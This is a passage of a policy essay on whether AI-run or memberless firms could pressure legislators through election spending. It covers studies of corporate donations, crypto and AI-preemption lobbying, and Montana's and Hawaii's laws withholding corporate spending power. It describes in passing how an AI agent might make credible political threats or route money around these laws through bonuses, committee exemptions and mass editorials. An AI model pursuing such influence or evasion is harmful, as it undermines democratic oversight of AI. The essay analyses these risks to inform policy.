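A fund also has less to spend on each legislator when several defy it at once. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that 11 sugar PACs, each with $10,000 in reserve, could have threatened every House winner with $110,000, or $48 million across 435 seats. That total counts the same reserves 435 times. If 40 legislators refuse Ridgeline together, its $10 million comes to $250,000 for each, which few of them would fear.

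The firm's demand is harder to communicate without personal contact. The firm could put "Vote against the Hale bill" in an advertisement or post an exact amendment on its website. Interest groups already publish scorecards of the votes they want. (A private offer to trade spending for a vote would risk a bribery charge.) But bills change, and the legislator will want to know whether the new wording is good enough. An AI agent could answer by email, but she would still need some reason to believe that its answer would hold next week.

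A new firm has no record of spending against legislators, so it would probably have to fund a campaign against one before others believed its threats. Software might make those threats more credible. After a vote, a human donor gains little by punishing legislators who voted the wrong way, and may decide to save the money. A program with fixed instructions would spend it anyway. If legislators expected that, the firm might seldom have to carry out the threat.

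Legislators would first have to believe that the agent's instructions were fixed. They can't easily inspect the software, and the firm's founder might have kept a way to change it. Reporters talked one of Andon Labs' agents into giving away its inventory, so a senator's staff might reasonably try to talk a political agent out of its threat. A much simpler program would be harder to persuade, but it couldn't judge whether a rewritten clause met the firm's demand. It is hard to build a program that is rigid enough to make the threat believable and flexible enough to stop once the demand is met.

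Legislators might also resent the threat enough to refuse on principle. Giving in to a trucking company is ordinary politics, but doing the same for an ownerless program could end a legislator's career if it became public. Legislators could even respond by changing the law that lets such firms exist.

### Company value after close elections

If politicians do favors for corporate donors, a company should be worth more when a candidate it funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this with data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades, and summarized the results for the Cato Institute. They focused on very close races in which a firm had funded only one candidate. Luck largely decides such races, so firms whose candidates barely won should otherwise resemble firms whose candidates barely lost.

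The two groups' stock returns were essentially identical. A second test, which followed betting odds during Senate campaigns, had the same result, as did an analysis of elections after *Citizens United*. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a firm's value for each additional winning candidate. Smaller gains could still far exceed the size of a contribution, since 0.3 percent of a $20 billion company is $60 million and a PAC contribution costs a few thousand dollars.

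Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found much larger effects. After close special elections for Congress, firms that had backed the winner outperformed firms that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. The effect is easier to isolate in special elections because they fall at odd times, when less other political news is moving prices. But special elections are rare, so the larger study probably deserves more weight.

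Neither study provides much evidence about threats. In the model, both candidates in an even race concede the same amount, so the company is equally well off whoever wins, and its stock shouldn't move. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* is more relevant to threats because it examined stock prices around major regulatory decisions that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving. A company that loses permission to give also loses the power to threaten, yet the decisions had no apparent effect on how investors valued the affected firms.

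### State policy after *Citizens United*

*Citizens United* ended state bans on corporate election spending, which let researchers study the effects on policy as well as on election results. Twenty-three states had such bans before the ruling, and 15 of them also banned union spending.

Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, studied the states whose bans on corporate election spending were struck down by *Citizens United* in 2010. They compared each one with a "synthetic" state, an average of unaffected states weighted to match the real state's policy from 2000 to 2009, and attributed any later gap to the ruling. Through 2016, top corporate tax rates in the affected states fell about 4 percent below the synthetic ones, and about 8 percent below in the eight states that had banned only corporate spending. Rules on civil lawsuits also moved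 in companies' favor. Laws on abortion, guns and the government's power to take property showed no significant change, which makes a general shift to the right a less likely explanation.

The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, cites these tax cuts as an effect of the ruling. A 4 percent cut to a 7 percent tax rate lowers it by only 0.28 percentage points, which would save a company with $100 million in taxable profit $280,000 a year.

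Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling and found no significant effect on taxes. They compared percentage changes in 21 affected states with those in 27 others, before and after 2010, and followed the states to 2020. They checked corporate tax rates, personal and sales taxes, tax revenue, and special deals for individual companies.

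The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Slattery and colleagues estimated that corporate tax rates fell by 5 percent, slightly more than the 4 percent in the other study, but their estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They could generally rule out only cuts larger than 10 to 20 percent, so their results are consistent with a 4 percent cut.

The studies' methods explain much of the difference in precision. A synthetic twin can fit a state's past closely, but Slattery and her co-authors think the method leaves researchers too much discretion. Their simpler comparison assumes that tax rates in both groups of states would have changed by similar percentages without the ruling. The studies disagree more sharply about the states that had banned only corporate spending, where Gilens and colleagues found their largest effect and Slattery's team reported a more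 precise estimate of no effect. A small cut in corporate taxes seems possible, but the evidence doesn't establish one.

Even a true effect of zero would not prove that money is useless. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Slattery and her co-authors suggest that large multinationals may already avoid most state taxes. The old bans may also have done little to limit companies' influence. In *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018) found that limits on PAC gifts have large effects on other political spending, such as lobbying. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) add charitable giving, political connections and mobilizing employees to the list of substitutes. A memberless firm has no employees to mobilize and no established political connections, so a ban on its advertising would reduce its influence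 more than it would reduce Ridgeline's.

Gilens and his co-authors offer an explanation close to the threat model. Corporate and union spending remained small compared with what candidates raised, but officeholders may have responded because they knew companies could spend more. If so, that would help an AI-run firm. But the companies in these states also had lobbyists who could tell legislators which tax the companies wanted cut, and neither study separates the effect of lobbying from the effect of the money.

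### Cryptocurrency laws after the 2024 election

Fairshake met all the conditions for a believable threat. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, who lost her primary. Sherrod Brown, whom it also opposed, lost in November. Fairshake then announced that it had more than $100 million ready for 2026. Stand With Crypto was already grading legislators, so they could see what the industry wanted.

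In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate vote was 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and the House vote was 308 to 122. Among recent laws, it is probably the best candidate for one that passed because legislators feared Fairshake.

But Republicans had also won the White House and the Senate, and President Trump had promised to help the industry, in which his family had business interests. Many legislators thought stablecoins needed rules anyway. In May 2024, months before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. They voted after the attack on Porter, so they may have been responding to a threat, or they may have sincerely supported the bill.

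The details of the law suggest that people still mattered. Ruben Gallego, one of the Democrats crypto groups had backed in 2024, helped block the bill in May 2025 while Democrats negotiated over money laundering and foreign issuers. He voted for it in June, after the text had changed. The final law also forbids issuers to pay interest to stablecoin holders. Banks, which have managers and customers in nearly every district, won that restriction even though the crypto industry had a far more intimidating super PAC.

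In January 2026 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on social media that his company could not support the Senate's draft of a wider crypto bill. The Banking Committee postponed its vote. An AI agent could have written the post, and senators could read it without meeting anyone. But they took it seriously because they had been negotiating with Coinbase's people and knew how much the company's support mattered.

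### The contest over state AI laws

The AI industry has had less success with preemption, which would override state AI laws with a federal one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had objected, and senators tend to know them well.

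Leading the Future formed only the following month. It soon had pledges of more than $100 million and publicly supported a single national standard. Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn, but congressional leaders left it out in December. This suggests that a visible fund is not enough by itself to change a law.

This is evidence that a large fund does not get quick results, but the network had not yet defeated any candidates, and a rival network was forming. Legislators may also have feared voters' dislike of AI more than the advertisements. Without the money, support for preemption might have been even weaker.

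The industry did gain something that month when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an order can't repeal those laws by itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, had pushed for the order, and he was the kind of personal connection that a memberless firm lacks.

New York's governor signed Alex Bores's AI law in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to a milder California law. Leading the Future had already named Bores as a target, so that threat may have contributed to the changes. But technology companies had also been lobbying the governor directly, and matching California was a sensible policy in its own right.

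The network was still campaigning for federal preemption in the 2026 midterms. Bores's defeat gave it a record of acting against opponents, though its losses in November weakened that record. A vote on preemption in the Congress that meets in January 2027 would be a better test than any so far, especially if researchers compared the votes of legislators the network had threatened and similar ones it had ignored.

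### How much influence survives without a person

A firm with money but no personal contact with legislators would do best when it wanted them to leave something alone. Hale could let his bill die in committee without asking the firm anything or drafting a word. Publicly demanding a yes or no vote would also work fairly well if the firm had a large fund and had used it before.

Without personal contact, money would achieve much less if the firm wanted a new law. Software can draft a competent amendment and post it online, but a legislator has to introduce it, and her colleagues will ask for changes. In the crypto case, even a donor that had recently spent $133 million had to bargain over the text and lost an important clause. The industry in the preemption case did worse, although it had money, lobbyists and an ally in the White House.

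Obscure clauses are the hardest cases to judge. In the threat model, a candidate concedes when that would lose her fewer votes than refusing. Almost no voter would punish her for supporting a clause that counts time at a loading dock as rest, so a small threat should be enough. But if no voter has heard of a clause, she may not understand it either, and somebody would have to explain to her why a company was ready to spend $10 million over it.

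## Whether states can take the power to spend away from companies

*Citizens United* protects company spending on elections, so a legislature can't simply forbid it. Tom Moore, a former FEC lawyer now at the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that a state can instead decline to give companies the power to spend on elections, because states create companies and choose their powers. Voters in Montana and legislators in Hawaii adopted versions of his idea in 2026, and opponents are challenging both laws in federal court.

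### A power and a right

A right protects someone from government interference when she does something. A power, in Moore's sense, is the ability to do it at all. Suppose an aunt leaves $1 million in trust for her nephew's education and names a lawyer as trustee. The lawyer has the same right as anyone else to campaign for Dana Ruiz. But the will gave her power to spend the trust's money only on education, so nobody would call it censorship that she can't spend it on the campaign.

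Moore (2026), in *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee*, compares corporate election spending to flying. People have no power to fly, so a Supreme Court ruling that they had a right to fly would not enable them to do it. He thinks a right to spend on elections would be just as useless to a company whose state had never given it the power to spend.

Moore's legal argument starts with the 1819 Dartmouth College case, in which the Supreme Court described a corporation as a creature of law with only the properties its charter gives it. Nearly every state then reserved the right to change its companies' charters. Early charters let a company do little more than build its bridge or run its bank. States began granting much broader powers in the nineteenth century, partly because they were competing for companies' business. Moore says the Supreme Court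 has never had to decide whether a state must grant companies the power to spend on politics.

Many states also deny out-of-state companies any power that local ones lack, so Montana would not need Delaware's agreement to bind a Delaware company. Moore would enforce the limits through an old doctrine that an act beyond a company's powers is void. In 1890, for example, a New York sugar refiner lost its charter for joining a monopoly.

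### Montana's Initiative 194

Montana voters approved Initiative 194, also called the Montana Plan, on November 3, 2026. With 97 percent of the vote counted, the result was 65 to 34 percent (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it.

The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* gives the initiative's full text. The initiative applies to every "artificial person", meaning an entity that gets its existence, legal status or limited liability from state law, including companies, LLCs, partnerships, nonprofits and trade associations. It bars them from paying or contributing anything of value to support or oppose a candidate, a party, a political committee or a ballot question. Under it, Ridgeline Freight could not buy a radio spot against a Montana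 candidate or fund a super PAC to do so.

Published accounts differ on which elections the law covers. Mabie includes federal races, while *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*, from the law firm Holtzman Vogel Baran Torchinsky, describes a ban limited to state candidates and ballot questions. The law's text refers to candidates "in an election held in this state", which would naturally include Montana's elections for Congress. But federal campaign finance law overrides state law on federal elections, so a court might confine the ban to state and local races. Moore's side could answer that the ban is corporation law, not campaign finance law.

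The law exempts government bodies, political committees and individuals acting for themselves. It also exempts genuine news, commentary and editorials, unless a party, a political committee or a candidate controls the publisher.

The law covers out-of-state companies that do business or hold property in Montana. A company that does neither still counts as doing business there once it "directly or indirectly undertakes, finances, or directs" election spending in the state. Under this wording, Ridgeline might break the law by giving to a national super PAC that later advertised in Montana.

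A company that breaks the law loses the privileges Montana gave it, including limited liability, which normally protects owners from paying the company's debts. To get them back, it must give up an amount equal to everything it spent and certify that it will comply in future. The spending is also void, so a radio station might be unable to collect an unpaid bill for an advertisement.

The initiative's backers originally wanted a constitutional amendment. Flathead Beacon's *Ballot initiative to restrict dark money in Montana elections advances* (2026) reports that Attorney General Austin Knudsen found that version legally insufficient and that the Montana Supreme Court agreed. The backers settled for an ordinary law, which the legislature can amend or repeal.

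Opponents sued in federal court on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute, the Montana Family Foundation and the state Republican Party's central committee, which says company gifts help pay for its independent expenditures. They argue that the law is too vague and violates the freedoms of speech, assembly and the press. Knudsen, now a defendant, had declined to comment when Mabie's article appeared in mid-November. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

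### Hawaii's Act 11

Hawaii had passed its own law six months earlier. According to Ballotpedia, 41 Democrats and nine Republicans voted for it in the state House, and one Republican voted against it. Governor Josh Green signed it as Act 11 on May 14, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) calls the creation of a company "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right".

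Act 11 covers much the same entities as Montana's law, including out-of-state companies that do business in Hawaii. It applies to spending on candidates and ballot measures but exempts genuine news and commentary. It also exempts political action committees, parties and candidates' committees, according to Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary (2026), an earlier draft would have punished violations with the loss of state privileges such as limited liability.

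The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce followed in September, arguing that the law would silence groups because legislators dislike who is speaking (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). Both asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while their cases continue. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by an advocacy group that supports the law, follows both suits. Judge Leslie Kobayashi heard arguments in the first case on October 13. In November she canceled the hearing in the second and said she would decide from the written briefs. She does not appear to have ruled in either case by early December.

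The state attorney general's office is defending a law it opposed. Under Attorney General Anne Lopez, the office had warned legislators that the law would be difficult and costly to defend, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026). Gov. Green decided not to reappoint Lopez. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urged state senators to ask Green's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the law.

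### The case against these laws

Montana voters banned corporate election spending in 1912, after years in which copper magnates had dominated the state's politics. The Montana Supreme Court upheld the ban even after *Citizens United*, partly because of this history. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012). In a brief unsigned opinion, the Court found no meaningful difference between Montana's law and the federal ban it had struck down in *Citizens United*.

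Moore can fairly argue that *Bullock* did not settle whether a state could withhold the power to spend, because the 1912 law banned spending by companies that already had that power. But the new laws would stop the same companies from buying the same advertisements. Bradley Smith, a Republican former FEC commissioner quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026), calls the approach "semantic lawyerly tricks".

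The more precise objection relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars a government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. A city doesn't have to rent out market stalls, for example, but if it does, it can't require the stallholders to stop criticizing the mayor. Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law expert at UCLA, thinks Moore's plan is sound as corporate law but would fail for this reason.

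Moore replies that nobody gives up a right by forming a company, because its owners can still buy advertisements with their own money. He relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar clinics from using federal family-planning funds for abortion-related work. The clinics could still do that work separately, and Moore thinks Ridgeline's owners are in a similar position.

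The comparison is weak because the government in *Rust* was deciding how to spend its own money. Montana gives Ridgeline a legal form, but Ridgeline earned its $10 million from customers. Ridgeline's owners can speak separately, but the Court struck down the federal ban in *Citizens United* even though owners could do the same there. The majority also endorsed an earlier statement by Justice Scalia that a state may not require a company to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for its legal advantages. That comes close to answering the question Moore says the Court has never faced.

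Moore cites Scalia's concurrence in *Citizens United* for support. Scalia wrote that even if nineteenth-century law had generally treated corporate political spending as beyond a company's powers, judges could not tell from this whether the government could suppress spending that a charter did authorize. Moore infers that a state may treat unauthorized spending as void without raising a First Amendment question. This doesn't follow, because Scalia was discussing only authorized spending.

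If states could avoid the First Amendment by redefining a company's powers, they could also withhold the power to publish criticism of the governor. Moore's model law and both new state laws exempt the press, but under his theory a legislature could remove that exemption at any time. A newspaper company would then have no right to print an editorial, just as Ridgeline would have no right to buy a radio spot. A court would almost certainly reject that result, so Moore needs to explain why withholding the power to spend on elections is different.

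The NAACP's cases against Alabama are another obstacle. Alabama tried to expel the civil rights organization, a New York corporation, partly because it had not registered as an out-of-state company. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP, holding that the case concerned people's freedom to associate rather than a company's privilege of doing business. Owen Yeates, the Grassroot Institute's lawyer, likewise describes corporations in Reason as groups through which individuals exercise their own rights.

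Moore's argument is also weaker for out-of-state companies than for local ones. If a Delaware company's only activity in Montana is buying one advertisement, Montana has given it no privilege except perhaps permission to speak. Under the initiative, the advertisement itself counts as doing business, which makes the law look like an ordinary ban on spending.

Moore also argues that judges could not restore companies' power to spend even if they disagreed with him, because they can only strike words out of a law, not write new powers into it. He therefore recommends a "nonrevival" clause, which Montana adopted, to stop the old, broader powers from returning if a court strikes down the new limits. But a federal judge could order Montana's officials not to punish companies for political spending. That would give the plaintiffs most of what they want, although a radio station might still worry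 that its contracts were void.

Hawaii's legislators seem to have chosen the opposite approach. According to an AI-generated summary in Honolulu Civil Beat's *SB 2471* (2026), the whole act becomes void if a final judgment blocks any part of it. That would keep ordinary companies from losing the powers they need to do business, but it would also make the law easier to defeat.

Lower courts will probably block both laws, at least as they apply to ordinary companies and nonprofits. Moore's theory is serious corporate law, and he is right that the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law written quite like these. But a lower-court judge would have to explain why Ridgeline may not run an advertisement that *Citizens United* plainly protects, and the justices would be unlikely to accept an explanation that depends on the word "power".

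### How the laws would affect AI-run firms

If the laws survived, an AI-managed Ridgeline could no longer spend treasury money on Montana's elections, but its shareholders could still spend their own money. Ridgeline could pay them a $10 million dividend in September, and they could give it to a super PAC. The agent would have to persuade them, which it did not have to do when it controlled the money, and some would probably spend their dividends on other things.

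Moore's main answer to the constitutional objection is that a firm's owners, such as Ridgeline's, are free to speak for themselves. This answer doesn't work for a memberless firm, which has no shareholders to pay and so would have nobody to spend through if the law stopped it from spending its own money. The lack of owners makes the ban easier to defend on the association rationale but harsher on the listener rationale, because there may be no one else willing to run the firm's advertisements.

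Montana's law might survive for companies with no people in them even if it failed for all others. The law's text calls for courts to preserve any application that is constitutional, so a judge could follow the NAACP ruling and protect companies through which people associate, while leaving the ban in place for companies with no people in them. But a judge who found the law far too broad might strike it down entirely. The current cases don't raise the issue because the plaintiffs have members, donors or readers.

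Taking away limited liability would also threaten nobody at a memberless firm, because limited liability protects a company's owners and the firm has none. A memberless firm registered in Delaware would also keep its Delaware privileges. The attorney general could still sue to stop the spending or recover the money, and stations might refuse to sell airtime under a contract the law declares void. Another section voids any clause in an operating agreement that gives a company political spending power. That would affect a memberless firm set up in Montana more directly, because its operating agreement gives the software authority over the company.

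The political committee exemption leaves a larger gap. A wealthy founder could set up a memberless firm as a super PAC, give it her own money and then step away. As an individual she may give any amount, and the initiative doesn't restrict a committee's lawful activities. The firm would need a human treasurer, and it couldn't take money from other companies for Montana races. The law might therefore let software spend a founder's gift on elections, even though it would bar software from spending what it earned running a cloud-storage business.

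An AI-run firm could also try to use the exemption for news. It could start a news site and publish hundreds of editorials a day against a candidate, because software makes them very cheap to write. A court would have to decide whether they were "bona fide" commentary.

Both laws also let companies keep lobbying legislators, which Moore's plan does deliberately. An AI-run firm could therefore still hire the people it needs to explain what it wants.

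### Paying people who then give

An AI-managed firm could also try to get around the laws by paying people who then make political donations. The federal ban on giving in another person's name prohibits paying them on the understanding that they will pass the money on. Such payments would probably also break Montana's law, because the firm would be paying to support a candidate. A dividend or ordinary salary with no conditions is lawful, even if the recipient donates it.

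In an intermediate case, Ridgeline's agent could look up the company's managers' past donations, which are public, and give larger bonuses to those who already support Ruiz, without ever mentioning politics. The managers might donate more because they had more money, but nobody would have promised anything or followed an instruction. A prosecutor would struggle to show that Ridgeline was the real donor unless the plan appeared in the agent's records.

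Bonuses would be an expensive way to influence an election. People keep most of what they earn, so $10 million in bonuses might produce only a few hundred thousand dollars in donations. A memberless firm could do the same by hiring people who shared its aims, but it would have to pay for their work and trust them to donate without being asked.

Justin Levitt of Loyola Law School told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that keeping companies out of elections might change little overall, because wealthy individuals spend far more. If so, the laws' main effect would be to ensure that people decide where the money goes, with only a small reduction in total spending.

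### Other measures

Other measures would close different routes, and most of them were not written with AI-run firms in mind.

| Measure | What it would close to an AI-managed firm | What it would close to a memberless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's and Hawaii's laws | Spending treasury money on covered elections | The same, unless the firm is a political committee |
| Laws denying AI legal personhood | Nothing | Nothing, because the LLC is the legal person |
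| Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs | Large gifts to super PACs in state races | The same |
| Wider disclosure rules | Secret spending | Secret spending, though there may be no person to name |
| Constitutional amendment | Potentially every spending route, including owners' gifts | Potentially every spending route |

**Laws against AI personhood.** Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would stop a court from treating software as a person, but a memberless firm doesn't need its software to be one. The Ohio bill against AI personhood would go further by barring AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. That could prevent an agent from formally running Ridgeline, but human directors could still hold the titles and follow the agent's advice. Requiring every LLC to have a human member with real control would address memberless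 firms more directly, at least in the states that adopted it.

In 2024 Maine's voters limited what any one donor could give a super PAC for state elections to $5,000 a year. Supporters argued that a donor and a candidate can trade a favor for a gift to a super PAC, even if the super PAC then spends independently. They wanted the Supreme Court to reconsider the reasoning in *SpeechNow*, the 2010 appeals court ruling that made super PACs possible. Two conservative political committees sued, and a federal magistrate judge blocked the limit in July 2025. The measure's defenders appealed. The Center for American Progress also wants to challenge *SpeechNow*, as it explains in *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs*.

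Maine's cap would apply to human donors as well as companies, but it would not limit direct advertising. An AI-run firm could still spend $10 million on advertisements it bought itself, though it would have to put its own name on them. That could be a serious disadvantage if voters dislike the idea of software trying to influence who becomes governor.

**Disclosure rules.** In November 2026, 81 percent of Michigan's voters approved Proposal 2. Part of it would make more groups register and disclose their finances if they mention candidates in advertisements. That part was aimed at advertisements that criticize a candidate without asking for a vote, which a memberless firm could run to avoid a narrower ban. On December 2, the day before the law took effect, Judge Paul Maloney blocked that part for 28 days. He thought it would apply to nearly anyone who discussed political issues at any time,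 according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026).

The order concerns the breadth of Michigan's rule, not whether states may require disclosure at all. CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2* reports that the state has until December 16 to respond to a request for a longer injunction. A narrower rule would have a better chance in court, since the Supreme Court has generally accepted disclosure of election spending. But a memberless firm has no owners to list, so a useful rule would have to require the firm to disclose that software controls it and who supplied its money.

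**A constitutional amendment.** An amendment would avoid the question of whether *Citizens United* protects AI-run firms, because it would change the Constitution the ruling interprets. The Democracy for All Amendment would let Congress and the states set reasonable limits on election spending and ban companies from it. The We the People Amendment would reserve constitutional rights for human beings. Both would also let governments limit what Ridgeline's owners spend, which could stop the owners from giving their dividends to super PACs. Moore's plan would still allow this.

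Ratification of a constitutional amendment is a long way off, and legislatures would still have to write the spending limits afterward. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. In 2014 an earlier version of the Democracy for All Amendment got 54 votes in the Senate, too few to end debate. A state can pass a law like Montana's with a simple majority, but Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported in May 2026 that bills in at least 14 other states had not gotten very far.
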